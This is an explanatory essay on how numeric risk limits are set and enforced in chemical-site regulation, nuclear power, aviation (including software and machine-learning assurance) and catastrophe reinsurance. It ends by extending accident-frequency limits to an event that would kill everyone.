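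Sites with large enough inventories of dangerous substances must also comply with the Control of Major Accident Hazards (COMAH) Regulations. Every operator must write a policy for preventing major accidents, according to HSE's *Control Of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH)*. Those with the largest inventories must also submit a safety report that identifies the possible accidents, estimates their likelihood and consequences, and demonstrates that the operator has taken "all measures necessary".

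Inspectors who assess these reports put good practice ahead of the risk estimates. Where an estimate is very uncertain, or the worst accident could kill many people, HSE also expects the operator to adopt any safeguard that looks reasonable on its face (*HID's approach to ALARP decisions*).

The COMAH Regulations also require regular inspections, by default at least once a year for the sites with the largest inventories and at least every three years for the others. The authorities must prohibit a site, or part of it, from operating if the measures to prevent or limit major accidents are seriously deficient. They may also do so if the operator fails to submit its safety report on time. HSE normally leads when the danger is to people, and the Environment Agency when it is to the environment, according to the Environment Agency's *Control of major accident hazards (COMAH) offences*.

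A prohibition has much the same effect as a reactor shutdown, but inspectors have to judge whether safeguards are "seriously deficient" instead of relying on a measurement, as a reactor operator can with coolant pressure. The legal test does not include an accident frequency.

Neighbours have fewer powers. They can ask a court to review a council's decision to grant planning permission, and they can sue for damages after an accident. But the Health and Safety at Work Act gives them no right to sue over a breach of its general duties, so before an accident they depend largely on the regulator.

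### Fifty sites above the criterion

HSE used information from operators to estimate the societal risk around every COMAH site in Britain. O'Donnell reported in 2009 that about 50 of some 1,400 sites exceeded HSE's 2001 criterion of one accident killing 50 or more people every 5,000 years. If 50 sites were at that limit, Britain would expect such an accident at one of them about once a century. The true rate could be lower, because HSE's planning assessments use cautious estimates.

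O'Donnell describes consultations and trials but no orders to the 50 operators, which fits HSE's policy of not enforcing reductions in purely societal risk. HSE ran the trials in three council areas with a total of seven major-hazard sites. It calculated the risk to the existing population and to the population expected once the councils had carried out their development plans. One method mapped expected deaths per hectare. Red squares marked places with more than 0.01 expected deaths a year, where further building would be inadvisable.

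HSE planned to introduce a new system in 2010 or 2011, but the matter was still unsettled in 2018. Still, in the experience of Stanley and colleagues, local societal risk sometimes influenced planning decisions about places such as schools and hospitals. Howe, of HSE's planning support team, has since told a council that HSE is not a statutory consultee on local plans, in which councils decide where building should go.

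A site can exceed the criterion without any change to the plant if a council allows houses to be built around it. Some companies called it unfair to make them pay for safeguards in that situation, according to HSE's *Proposals for revised policies to address societal risk*, a summary of responses to the 2007 consultation. Most respondents thought that whoever increased the risk should pay, so an operator would pay for changes at the plant and a developer for the effects of new housing. This seems a fair way to divide the cost of future increases, but it doesn't settle who should pay where the houses were built decades ago.

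Some respondents, mainly from industry, also doubted that the calculations were precise enough to judge a particular site. They had good grounds for concern.

### Seven teams, one ammonia plant

Between 1998 and 2001, the European project ASSURANCE asked seven expert teams, including HSE's assessors and the Dutch research institute TNO, to analyse the same ammonia plant. The plant had a refrigerated tank for 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurised tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and lorries. The teams worked from the same documents and had one site visit. *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) compared their results.

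Six teams estimated how often each accident would happen, and their estimates for the rupture of one 10-inch pipe differed by a factor of 20,000. Much of the gap came from different assumptions about the plant. One team considered 10 metres of pipe and others up to 900, and they disagreed about how many hours a year the pipe was in use. Once all the teams assumed the same length and hours, the factor fell to about six.

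Common assumptions reduced the disagreement much less for the arm that unloads ammonia lorries, where the estimates still differed by a factor of 14,000. One team had divided the accident into four possible causes, found published data for only one, and used its own judgement for the other three. Without that team's estimate, the others differed by a factor of 40.

The teams also disagreed about what would happen after a release. For a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank, some modelled the whole contents escaping into the air at once, while others assumed that the outer concrete wall would hold the liquid. For a ruptured ship's tank in still weather, the teams' estimates of the distance at which the gas could kill 1 per cent of people ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres.

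Five teams produced comparable risk contours:

| Yearly risk of death | Smallest average radius | Largest average radius |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 125 m | 1,310 m |
| 1 in a million | 820 m | 1,676 m |

A Dutch planner could have allowed houses 900 metres from the plant using one team's analysis, but would have had to refuse them at 1,600 metres using another's. That difference is serious, but the teams' distances to the one-in-a-million contour varied only about twofold, far less than many of their accident frequencies.

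The six teams largely agreed on which accidents were the most and least likely. They all found that the plant exceeded the Dutch guide for group risk, although the project had invented an unusually dense population around it. But their estimates of how many people could die in an accident with a frequency of 1 in 100,000 a year ranged from 20 to 2,000. On this evidence, risk assessment is much better for identifying which part of a plant to improve than for deciding whether a site is just inside or outside a limit.

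The exercise probably exaggerated the disagreement in some respects, since the teams had little contact with the plant's staff. But an ordinary site gets only one analysis, so nobody sees how much a second team's results would have differed.

In the earlier example, a tenfold error in the hose's failure rate would change the advice. If the hose broke 1,000 times in a million years instead of 100, the risk at the house would be 12.6 in a million, and the house would be in the inner zone, where HSE advises against houses. If the hose broke only 10 times, the risk would be 0.72 in a million, and the house would be in the outer zone, where HSE would not advise against even a primary school.

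The Dutch government has dealt with this problem by requiring analysts to use a particular program, Safeti-NL, and follow its manual. Two analysts who study the same plant should then draw similar contours, and an official can check whether they followed the manual. This makes the rule's results more predictable but not necessarily more accurate, since every analyst will repeat the same mistake if, for example, the prescribed failure rate for hoses is wrong.

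British regulators and companies have been writing a common guideline, partly because of how some operators wanted to calculate risk. Neilson and Nicholls, in *Understanding Major Hazard Human Harm Risk Assessment (MHHHRA) for COMAH*, report that these operators wanted to divide the risk to the most exposed worker by the number of shifts or teams. With five teams, a risk of 1 in 5,000 a year would become 1 in 25,000 without any change at the plant. A draft of the guideline was open for comment until 27 February 2026, according to CATCH (2025), an industry training body. Publication was expected later that year, according to the Chemical Industry Journal's *New CDOIF Risk Assessment Guidance is coming*.

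### Tonnes, metres and methods

Authorities usually enforce a distance, an inventory limit or a prescribed method rather than the probability itself. A court can establish that a house is inside a contour, that a tank holds 120 tonnes when the consent allows 100, or that an analyst left out a scenario that the manual requires. It would find it much harder to decide whether the true risk at the house is 1.8 or 18 in a million, because at either level the house would most likely stand for centuries without a resident receiving a dangerous dose.

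The probability still determines how far away the line is and which safeguards an inspector asks for. The Dutch contour comes closest to an enforceable probability, because an authority must refuse houses inside it. Even there, the authority applies the result of a prescribed calculation that analysts made with standard failure rates.

Such a calculation can miss a change at the plant. If a British operator lets the valves on a tank corrode, the risk to the neighbours rises, but the zones stay where they are because HSE assumes that the operator obeys the law when it draws them. The neighbours then depend on an inspector finding the corroded valves and stopping the company from using the tank.

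## Dividing a top-level number among components, and the exception made for software

In risk budgeting, an engineer divides the maximum accident frequency for a whole site among the possible accidents. Each accident's share determines how reliable the valves, alarms and other safeguards against it have to be, and from that the engineer can work out how often staff should test a valve.

### Sharing a site limit among scenarios

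A site limit covers all the site's hazards together, so accidents that are each within the limit can together exceed it. *Confusion over Risk Criteria* (Nicholls and Smith, 2020) reports that analysts still often compare a single accident with the limit for a whole site.

They recommend targets that Stanley and colleagues derived from the British F-N line, which allows a site to have an accident that kills ten or more people no more than once in 1,000 years. Stanley and colleagues assumed that a site has ten scenarios of similar size and divided the limit equally among them, which gives each a limit of 1 in 10,000 a year. That would put the whole site on the edge of the top region, so they set the target for existing plants ten times lower, at 1 in 100,000 a year. They set the target for new plants at 1 in a million a year because they thought new plants should make more effort.

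The assumption of ten scenarios is a guess. Baybutt (2012), in *Understanding Risk Tolerance Criteria*, points out that the right number is uncertain unless analysts have identified every scenario, in which case they could add up the risks and compare the sum with the site limit. If a site had 40 scenarios, each at a tenth of the limit, its total risk would be four times the limit. Companies can also abuse the division. In Baybutt's example, a company splits a facility with twice the tolerable risk into two facilities that each meet the limit, without making anyone safer.

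### From a target to a test date

Chemical companies often use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA) to turn a scenario's target into requirements for equipment. Suppose a reaction vessel at an existing plant will burst and kill ten people if its cooling fails and nothing stops the reaction. The target is therefore 1 in 100,000 a year. The other figures are hypothetical.

| Event | Chance or frequency | Resulting frequency of a burst |
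|---|---|---|
| Cooling fails | Once in 5 years | 1 in 5 a year |
| Operator misses the alarm or reacts too late | 1 in 10 | 1 in 50 a year |
| Relief valve sticks | 1 in 10 | 1 in 500 a year |
| Automatic shutdown system fails | Must be at most 1 in 200 | 1 in 100,000 a year |

With only the operator and the relief valve, the vessel would burst 200 times as often as allowed. The shutdown system may therefore fail at most once in every 200 times it is needed.

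The system sits idle most of the time, and a fault in it can stay hidden until someone tests it. If a fault is equally likely to start at any moment between two tests, it stays hidden for half the interval on average. For a simple system with rare faults, this gives

chance of failure when needed ≈ fault rate × test interval / 2

If the system develops a hidden fault once in 50 years on average, the interval between tests must be no longer than 2 × (1/200) ÷ (1/50) years, or six months. With yearly tests, the chance of failure would rise to 1 in 100 and the vessel would burst twice as often as the target allows.

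The six-month interval is an operational limit. An inspector can check it against the maintenance log without knowing anything about F-N lines, and a manager who postpones the test breaks the limit even if nothing has burst.

The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the alarm and the shutdown system rely on the same temperature sensor, which is broken 1 per cent of the time. While it is broken, neither safeguard works, and only the relief valve can prevent a burst. These sensor failures alone would lead to a burst about once in 5,000 years, 20 times the target rate, however often staff tested the rest of the shutdown system.

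Nicholls and Smith think companies have become obsessed with meeting target numbers and have lost sight of whether they could do more. They suggest developing a simpler rule for cases that don't need a calculation. It might require one independent safeguard for a low-severity accident and two for a medium-severity one. An inspector could check that by counting, though the rule would treat a good safeguard and a mediocre one alike.

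### Core damage and the outage clock

American nuclear regulation starts from a more general limit. Under safety goals the NRC published in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 per cent to an average nearby resident's risk of dying in an accident, and nuclear operation should add no more than 0.1 per cent to the risk of dying of cancer. Since about 2 in 1,000 Americans die of cancer each year, the cancer goal comes to an added risk of about 2 in a million a year.

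To compare a plant with that goal directly, analysts have to model the release, the weather and the people downwind. The NRC therefore also adopted a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 a year for an earlier step in an accident, severe damage to the reactor core. A plant at that benchmark would still meet the cancer goal for accidents as long as each core-damage event gave the average neighbour less than a 1 in 50 chance of fatal cancer. The actual chance is likely to be much lower, because the containment building is meant to hold in the radioactivity. The benchmark guides the NRC's decisions, but a plant doesn't have to shut down merely because its estimate is higher.

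The duty to shut down comes from the plant's technical specifications, which are part of its licence. They list the equipment that must work and how long each item may be out of service. A typical plant has 72 hours to repair one of its emergency diesel generators. If staff miss the deadline, they must start shutting down the reactor on a timetable like the one described earlier.

Engineers originally set most of these times by judgement rather than by calculating back from the benchmark. The NRC later let plants use risk estimates to justify changes. Its guidance treats an outage as a small risk if it adds less than 1 in a million to the chance of core damage. Suppose a reactor's estimated core-damage frequency is 2 in 100,000 a year with everything working and 12 in 100,000 with one generator out. The outage adds risk at a rate of 1 in 10,000 a year, so the added risk reaches 1 in a million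 after a hundredth of a year, or about three and a half days.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes American nuclear regulators as an exception because they use risk thresholds to determine which safety measures are adequate. In most industries, companies compare the estimated risk with the threshold each time they make a major decision. A reactor's shift supervisor only has to keep track of time limits.

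### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation has the lowest numeric limit of the three industries. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American airliners, calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Each such condition must be "extremely improbable", meaning a probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour.

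The one-in-a-billion figure comes from British work on Concorde in the 1960s, according to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024). British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that the design of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one per 10 million flight hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which is one per billion flight hours.

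Suppose a manufacturer builds 1,000 airliners of one type and each flies 50,000 hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 5 per cent chance of ever occurring in the fleet. If the type had 100 such conditions, all at the limit, its owners should expect five accidents. The FAA says the figures aren't targets for accident rates, and that it has kept them because aircraft certified under them and its other rules have proved acceptably safe.

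One of those rules is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is. The FAA makes a narrow exception for failures that any experienced engineer would agree won't happen, and does not let manufacturers use probabilities to argue for it. A limit of zero is workable here because it applies to a design that engineers can examine and change before the aircraft flies.

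A catastrophe then normally needs at least two failures, and designers divide the one-in-a-billion limit between them. Suppose a backup valve can jam without anyone noticing. The FAA generally wants the chance that it has already jammed to be at most 1 in 1,000, which allows the main valve a failure rate of one in a million per flight hour. If the backup also jams once in a million hours on average, mechanics have to check it every 1,000 hours. The manufacturer may have to list this check among the aircraft's mandatory maintenance tasks. Time limits may also apply to flying with equipment the crew knows is broken.

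The FAA doesn't think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of errors by pilots or mechanics. Manufacturers instead have to show that the crew will notice a warning and can reasonably be expected to respond correctly. The LOPA example above, by contrast, puts the probability that the operator fails to respond at 1 in 10.

### Why software gets a level instead of a number

Aviation also leaves software out of the calculation. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (1988), an older edition of the guidance, explained that it was not feasible to assess the number or kinds of errors left in a program after design and testing.

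A valve fails because it wears out or has a manufacturing defect, and engineers can estimate how often this happens from the record of similar valves. A program, which does not wear out, fails because it has contained a mistake from the beginning, and it fails every time it meets the circumstances that trigger it. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, give the example of a program that mishandles 29 February. If it started running on 1 March 2016, it would have worked perfectly for 35,040 hours and then failed on 29 February 2020.

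Backups also help less with software. Three computers running the same program will all make the same mistake. Airlines can't rely on separately written programs to fail independently, since programmers tend to make mistakes in the same places. In a 1986 experiment by Knight and Leveson, which Daniels and Tudor describe, separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than independence would predict. A later analysis of the same data found that a majority vote among three versions was still five to nine times as reliable as a single version, though this gain was far smaller than three independent programs would give.

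Manufacturers therefore assign each program a development assurance level according to the harm its failure could do, from Level A for software that could cause a catastrophe to Level E for software with no effect on safety. Under DO-178C, the industry standard, developers must meet 71 objectives at Level A, 69 at Level B, 62 at Level C and 26 at Level D. For example, they have to trace the code back to written requirements and test it against them. At Level A, if a program deploys a brake only when the wheels are turning and the aircraft's weight is on them, the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself.

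An auditor can check whether a developer met all the objectives for a software level, so the level works as a limit on what the developer does. It doesn't imply a failure rate, and DO-178C warns against using it to derive one. Nobody can say how much the two extra objectives at Level A reduce the chance of a crash.

Other industries disagree about whether software can be given a failure probability. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment, puts safety functions in reliability bands and accepts some statistical evidence that a program belongs in one. The shutdown system in the LOPA example, including any software in it, would be in the band from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. Supporters argue that software failures are random in practice because, although a program's mistakes are always there, nobody knows when an input will trigger one. Daniels and Tudor accept this for something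 like a simple interlock with no memory of past inputs, but not for most programs. Supporters concede that testing can't confirm a figure near one in a billion.

The assurance levels are good evidence that a program meets its requirements, but much weaker evidence that the requirements are safe. Daniels and Tudor found that in nearly 30 years no airliner in passenger service had been destroyed because software developed to the aviation standard failed to meet its requirements. Several airliners crashed when software met requirements that were dangerous. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the software pushed the nose down after a sensor failed, as its requirements specified.

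### When most of the system is learned

Machine learning weakens that evidence, because developers train a neural network on data instead of writing out its behaviour. They can trace the code that runs the network to a requirement and test every line, but that code may do little more than multiply and add numbers. The network's behaviour depends on numbers set during training, and no one wrote a requirement for each of them. Europe's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), told a conference of aviation authorities that learned behaviour may be difficult to describe fully by breaking down requirements in the usual way, and that it can't be separated from the data and the training process.

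The agency has been developing a substitute called learning assurance. Developers have to define the conditions in which the network will operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and test how well the network's performance carries over to new data. If the safety assessment needs a number, they may try to convert the measured errors into a failure probability with a margin added. In its guidance of March 2024, EASA called linking the two "challenging" and noted that such error measures are averages. The average error can be very low even if the network fails consistently in one rare situation.

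The same guidance said that the agency would initially accept no machine-learning component at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, A and B, but planned to revisit this after gaining experience. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed extending its guidance to networks that learn by trial and error and to operations with no human present. Werner (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems*, finds little guidance on how developers should turn assumptions about the whole system into requirements for learning assurance.

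An aircraft maker can accept such a restriction because learned software is a small part of the aircraft. It can also use a conventional program to supervise a less trusted one. Rushby explains in *Aircraft Software Certification* that a Level C system with a Level A monitor may be able to replace a system built entirely to Level A. The monitor can be much simpler than the system it supervises because it only has to recognise and block dangerous commands.

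Risk budgeting does not work when nearly the whole system is learned. An analyst can calculate failure rates for the computers and their power supply, but that hardware accounts for little of the danger. The learned part would need most of the budget, and the analyst has neither a credible failure probability for it nor an assurance level with a track record like those used for conventional software.

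A monitor could still help if someone can specify the dangerous outputs in advance. This is fairly easy for an autopilot, where a short program can reject any command to bank the aircraft too steeply. It is much harder for a model that writes text and computer code on any subject, because whether an answer is dangerous can depend on who is asking and what they do next. A program to judge this would probably have to be learned as well.

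## How insurers limit losses by return period

Insurers estimate the probabilities of hurricanes and earthquakes that nobody has ever seen, and use them to decide whether an underwriter may sign a contract. Their risk appetites often cap the 1-in-250-year loss, meaning the loss they expect to reach or exceed once every 250 years on average. The clearest examples come from reinsurers, which insure other insurers and pay a share of their largest claims.

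### Measures of a rare loss

The exceedance probability of a loss is the chance that an insurer loses that amount or more in a year. The return period is one divided by that probability, so a "1 in 250 years" loss has a 0.4 per cent chance each year. If years are independent, the chance of at least one such loss in 30 years is 11.3 per cent (1 − 0.996³⁰). An exceedance curve plots each size of loss against its exceedance probability, as an F-N curve does for deaths.

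The industry calls the loss at a chosen return period the probable maximum loss, or PML. The name is misleading, since larger losses can happen. Arch Capital Group's *2025 SASB Report* warns that the company's figure "does not represent our total potential loss".

Tail value at risk is the average of all losses at or beyond the return period. Suppose two insurers each simulate 10,000 years of losses. The 250-year loss is the 40th largest, and for both it is $200 million. The first insurer's 40 worst years average $220 million because its contracts limit what it pays. The second has covered a whole city without such limits, and its 40 worst years average $600 million. Both have the same 250-year PML, but the second has nearly three times the tail value at risk.

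### From a storm to a curve

The simulated years come from a catastrophe model, which most insurers license from a specialist vendor. A hurricane model starts with a catalogue of thousands of hypothetical storms, each with a track, a strength and a yearly frequency based on past storms and physics. For each storm, the model estimates the wind speed at every insured building, then the damage, which depends on the building's materials, age and height. Finally, it applies the policy's terms. If a storm does $60,000 of damage to a house and the owner has agreed to pay the first $8,000, the insurer pays $52,000.

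Adding up the losses on each policy gives the insurer's loss from one storm. The model then draws storms at random to fill thousands of simulated years. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Catastrophe Risk Return Guidelines* (2016) explain how analysts turn these years into a curve. They rank the years by largest single loss for an occurrence curve and by total loss for an aggregate curve. A year with two hurricanes that cost $150 million each counts as $150 million on an occurrence curve and $300 million on an aggregate curve, so an insurer with a $200 million limit has to state which curve the limit applies to.

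### A cap of 20 per cent of equity

Suppose a reinsurer has $1 billion of equity (its assets minus its liabilities). Its board decides that the chance of losing more than 20 per cent of equity, or $200 million, to natural disasters in any one year must be no more than 1 in 250, after reinsurance. The underwriter responsible for Florida can't apply that limit directly, because it covers losses across the whole company, including those from earthquakes in Japan.

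Managers therefore give each peril its own cap. The caps can add up to far more than $200 million, because the worst year for hurricanes is unlikely to also be the worst year for earthquakes. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's *Bermuda Insurance Property and Casualty Market Catastrophe Risk and Stress Testing Analysis* (2025) shows how large the difference is for the island's biggest insurers. The table gives their average losses at 1 in 250 years, after reinsurance, beside hypothetical caps in similar proportions.

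| Peril | Bermuda average | Cap in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic hurricane | $791m | $160m |
| North American earthquake | $505m | $100m |
| European windstorm | $258m | $50m |
| Japanese earthquake | $149m | $30m |
| Japanese typhoon | $122m | $25m |
| Sum of the five | $1,825m | $365m |
| All perils, modelled together | $1,001m | $200m |

Analysts have to run the model on the whole portfolio to find out whether the combined loss is under $200 million.

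Managers then divide the hurricane cap among regions and allow Florida $110 million. The Florida underwriter can also commit up to $15 million on any one contract. Suppose the modelled loss for Florida is $104 million when a broker offers a contract that could pay out $15 million. The contract is within the underwriter's authority, but the model shows that it would add $9 million to the 250-year loss and take Florida to $113 million. The increase is less than $15 million because some of the worst storms for the rest of the portfolio would miss the houses it covers. The underwriter can take two-thirds of the contract, which would add about $6 million, or turn it down, or ask the company to buy more reinsurance first.

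Reinsurance that a reinsurer buys is called retrocession. Suppose the company's 250-year hurricane loss would be $260 million without retrocession. A contract that pays for losses between $160 million and $260 million reduces that figure to the $160 million cap. The company also pays for any losses above $260 million, so a $400 million hurricane would cost it $300 million, or 30 per cent of its equity, even though it was within its risk appetite before the hurricane.

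A loss cap set at one return period gives an insurer more reason to buy cover up to that point than beyond it. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's figures are consistent with this. The median insurer kept 49 per cent of its 1-in-50-year hurricane loss but 54 per cent of its 1-in-1,000-year loss.

The *Strategic report* in the reinsurer Lancashire's 2025 annual report describes a similar chain. The board sets tolerances as a percentage of capital and approves the reinsurance programme every year. Staff model the PMLs for natural disasters at least twice a quarter. Each underwriter has an individual authority, and colleagues review a sample of contracts before and after signing. If managers don't deal with a problem properly, the chief risk officer may go straight to the regulators. Lancashire stayed within its tolerances for all PMLs throughout 2025.

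### Published appetites

Arch Capital Group, a large insurer and reinsurer based in Bermuda, undertakes in its *2025 Financial Condition Report* (2026) to keep its estimated 1-in-250-year loss from any single event below 25 per cent of tangible equity, which excludes assets such as goodwill. On 1 January 2026, its largest such estimate was $1.9 billion, or 8.2 per cent of tangible equity, for a windstorm in south-east Florida.

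Arch Capital Group's limit would allow a modelled loss of about $5.7 billion, so Arch could triple its exposure without a breach. Since 2016 its largest modelled loss has never been above 9.2 per cent of tangible equity. Something other than the published limit must be keeping it that low, perhaps the finer limits in Arch's operating units or the price of the business on offer. Arch also reserves the right to change the limit at any time. Because the limit is a share of equity, it grows with the company. Arch's largest modelled loss has almost quadrupled in dollars since 2016 but has barely changed as a share of tangible equity.

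Conduit, a smaller reinsurer, has less capital relative to its possible losses. Conduit Holdings' *Strategic Report* puts the company's loss from a North Atlantic windstorm at about $110 million at 1 in 100 years and $185 million at 1 in 250. The larger loss is about 17 per cent of Conduit's $1.1 billion of equity. The board sets how much risk the company will take, both from a single event and in total.

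### Supervisors and rating agencies

The European Union's Solvency II rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. The calculation covers investment losses and other risks as well as disasters. An insurer that falls short must give its supervisor a recovery plan within two months and normally has six months to restore its capital. If it falls below a lower minimum and cannot quickly make up the shortfall, it loses its licence.

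Bermuda requires its largest commercial property and casualty insurers to hold capital equal to at least the 99 per cent tail value at risk, the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of years. This is slightly above the European figure if losses follow a bell-shaped distribution, and much higher if the very worst years are far worse than other bad years, as they often are with catastrophes.

Both rules depend on the insurer's estimate of probabilities. Lloyd's of London, a market in which separate syndicates sell insurance, also uses prescribed disasters, for which it specifies the event and the total cost to the industry, such as $134 billion for a hurricane in Miami-Dade or $90 billion for a San Francisco earthquake. Each syndicate then calculates its own loss. This doesn't require agreement on how likely the event is, and a syndicate whose model produces an unusually small loss stands out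 from the others.

The Bermuda Monetary Authority uses these scenarios in its own stress tests, which have three levels. Insurers first estimate their losses in 18 standard disasters, some taken from Lloyd's and some written by the regulator. They then report on scenarios closer to their own business, including the explosion of a two-tonne bomb. Finally, each insurer describes its own worst case. Of the 18 standard disasters, a hurricane in the north-eastern United States would cause the largest loss after reinsurance, 8.2 per cent of the sector's capital. The insurers' own worst cases left them with 64 per cent of their capital on average. The regulator uses the tests to judge whether an insurer's risks match its stated appetite, but not to set capital requirements.

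A rating downgrade adds a commercial penalty, because a reinsurer may then have to post collateral or return money to clients. Bermuda requires insurers to report what a downgrade of two notches or more would trigger. In *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*, a 2026 analysis of 20 reinsurers, S&P Global Ratings puts their 1-in-250-year annual loss at an average of 21 per cent of capital, close to the cap in the example above. The reinsurers had passed on about half of the exposure to others. S&P expects 19 of the 20 to keep their scores for capital and earnings after such a loss, and thinks the sector could withstand industry-wide losses of more than $300 billion.

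This is reassuring, but recent years have hardly tested it. Natural disasters cost the 20 reinsurers about $14.5 billion in 2025, against a budget of $21.5 billion. S&P Global Ratings considers that total milder than a 1-in-5-year loss. S&P also expects the reinsurers' appetite for catastrophe risk to weaken in 2027 because prices are falling. Insurers take more risk when it pays better, so a board's risk appetite depends partly on the market. Buying retrocession is also a commercial choice. Swiss Re recently cut the amount it buys for natural disasters, which slightly lowered its Swiss solvency ratio, but at 250 per cent the ratio was still at the top of its target range (Artemis, 2026).

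### What the models missed

Insurers adopted most of these methods after Hurricane Andrew hit Florida in August 1992. Many had estimated their worst loss from past claims, but Florida had seen few severe hurricanes in the preceding decades, and developers had built many houses along the coast during that time. Andrew cost insurers about $15 billion, and around ten of them failed. Few companies had relied on catastrophe models before Andrew, but the models became standard afterwards. Investors also set up new reinsurers in Bermuda.

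Hurricane Katrina, which caused more than $40 billion in insured losses in 2005, exposed gaps in the catastrophe models insurers used. The models handled wind much better than the flooding that followed when New Orleans's levees broke, and many insurers had entered poor data about the buildings they covered. Vendors then revised how the models account for storm surge and for the rise in repair costs when a whole region needs builders at once.

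In 2011, floods in Thailand covered industrial estates where factories made car parts and hard drives. Few insurers had a model of Thai floods, and many didn't know how many of their clients, or their clients' suppliers, were on the same estates. The insured loss was well over $10 billion. A peril without a model counts as zero in a PML unless somebody adds an allowance for it. The Bermuda Monetary Authority's guidelines distinguish modelled from non-modelled risks for this reason. They also note that in 2016 vendors' models could not add up the losses from one typhoon hitting the Philippines, Taiwan and Japan in turn.

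A change of model can push a company over its limit without a storm or a new contract. Also in 2011, Risk Management Solutions, one of the main vendors, released a new version of its US hurricane model that sharply raised the modelled losses of many insurers, especially on buildings well inland. If a company's 250-year loss was 18 per cent of equity and a new model raised it by 40 per cent, the loss would rise to about 25 per cent of equity. To get back under a 20 per cent cap, the company could buy retrocession or drop contracts as they came up for renewal. It could also raise the cap or switch to a model that produced a lower figure. Bermuda's regulator can partly guard against such a switch, because it can impose minimum upward adjustments on an insurer whose own adjustments differ substantially from market practice.

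When a whole market relies on catastrophe models from a few vendors, one error can leave every company short of capital at the same time. The Bermuda Monetary Authority warned of this and suggested limits based on total exposure instead of modelled loss. For example, a reinsurer could cap the total value of the Florida buildings it covers at $2 billion. The cap would apply regardless of the modelled loss, much as a limit on the tonnes stored in a tank applies regardless of the risk assessment.

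Conduit Holdings had a milder surprise in January 2025, when the Los Angeles wildfires caused what its chief executive called the largest loss in the company's history, according to The Royal Gazette. The fires added 14.5 percentage points to Conduit's ratio of claims and expenses to revenue. That implies a loss of about $113 million, based on the net revenue of $778 million reported in Investegate's *Preliminary results for year end 31 December 2025*. Conduit now expects to lose roughly as much in a 1-in-100-year Atlantic windstorm, yet the industry classes wildfire as a "secondary" peril. Conduit reassessed its risk appetite, bought more retrocession and changed its portfolio, and it expects these changes to greatly reduce its loss from a similar fire.

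### Why the limit works, and where it stops

Despite these failures, a return-period appetite controls employees' behaviour better than the banks' zero-tolerance statements do. An insurer has a list of what it covers and can rerun the model whenever the list changes. The modelled loss rises when the underwriter signs the contract, perhaps decades before a storm, so managers can see a breach in time to correct it. The underwriter can also refuse the business. Most property contracts last only a year, so an insurer that is over its limit can usually get back under it within months, whereas a chemical company can't shed the risk of a storage tank each year.

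The probability itself is hard to confirm, even from the records of many companies. Suppose 20 reinsurers each put the yearly chance of a given loss at 1 in 250, but the true chance is 1 in 100. If their losses were independent, there would be a 13 per cent chance that none of them had such a loss in ten years. In practice the same hurricane hits many of them, so their combined 200 years of records provide less evidence than 200 independent years would.

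A cap at 1 in 250 years also does not limit rarer losses. In a Bermuda Monetary Authority analysis, the average loss from all perils after reinsurance is 38 per cent higher at 1 in 1,000 years than at 1 in 250, although the Authority treats the 1-in-250-year event, for its own purposes, as the most extreme risk an insurer can face.

The more basic limitation is that shareholders cannot lose more than the company has. Suppose one disaster would cost the reinsurer in the example $1.5 billion and another would cost it $15 billion. Its shareholders would lose their $1 billion either way, and the remaining $500 million or $14 billion would fall on policyholders, or on whatever guarantee fund or government steps in. If the board cares only about the company's own money, it has no reason to prefer the smaller disaster.

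Capital rules are meant to protect policyholders, but the European requirement makes ruin rarer without limiting how much goes unpaid when it happens. Bermuda also requires a reverse stress test, in which each insurer identifies the conditions that would make its business non-viable. The test doesn't measure the harm beyond that point, but a tail average can if the model counts claims in full. A 1-in-10,000 yearly chance of a $15 billion loss contributes $150 million to a 99 per cent tail value at risk, while the same chance of a $1.5 billion loss contributes $15 million.

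Even a tail average includes only insured losses. Hurricane Melissa, one of the most intense hurricanes on record to make landfall, devastated Jamaica in 2025, but Conduit Holdings described its own exposure to the region as modest and the industry's insured losses as manageable.

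## What number would fit extinction, and whether it could be checked

An insurer's limit doesn't account for harm beyond what would bankrupt the company. A limit on how often people may die has no such ceiling, so we can calculate the frequency an existing limit would allow for an event that killed everyone, though the answer may not be trustworthy.

### Extending the British line

HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people at one industrial site as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The world has about 8.2 billion people, or 164 million times 50. If the F-N line has a slope of −1, the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths:

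(1 / 5,000) ÷ 164,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹²

That is about 1.2 in a trillion a year. With a slope of −2, the divisor is the square of 164 million:

(1 / 5,000) ÷ 164,000,000² ≈ 7 × 10⁻²¹

The first limit is less unrealistic than it looks. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years, a constant risk at that level would add up to about a 1 in 820 chance of extinction over the whole period.

The problem is that the result depends heavily on the slope. Between 50 and 500 deaths, the choice of slope changes the limit by at most a factor of ten, but at 8.2 billion deaths it changes the limit by a factor of 164 million. Starting from the advisory committee's original 500 deaths instead of HSE's 50 would also make the first result ten times looser and the second a hundred times looser.

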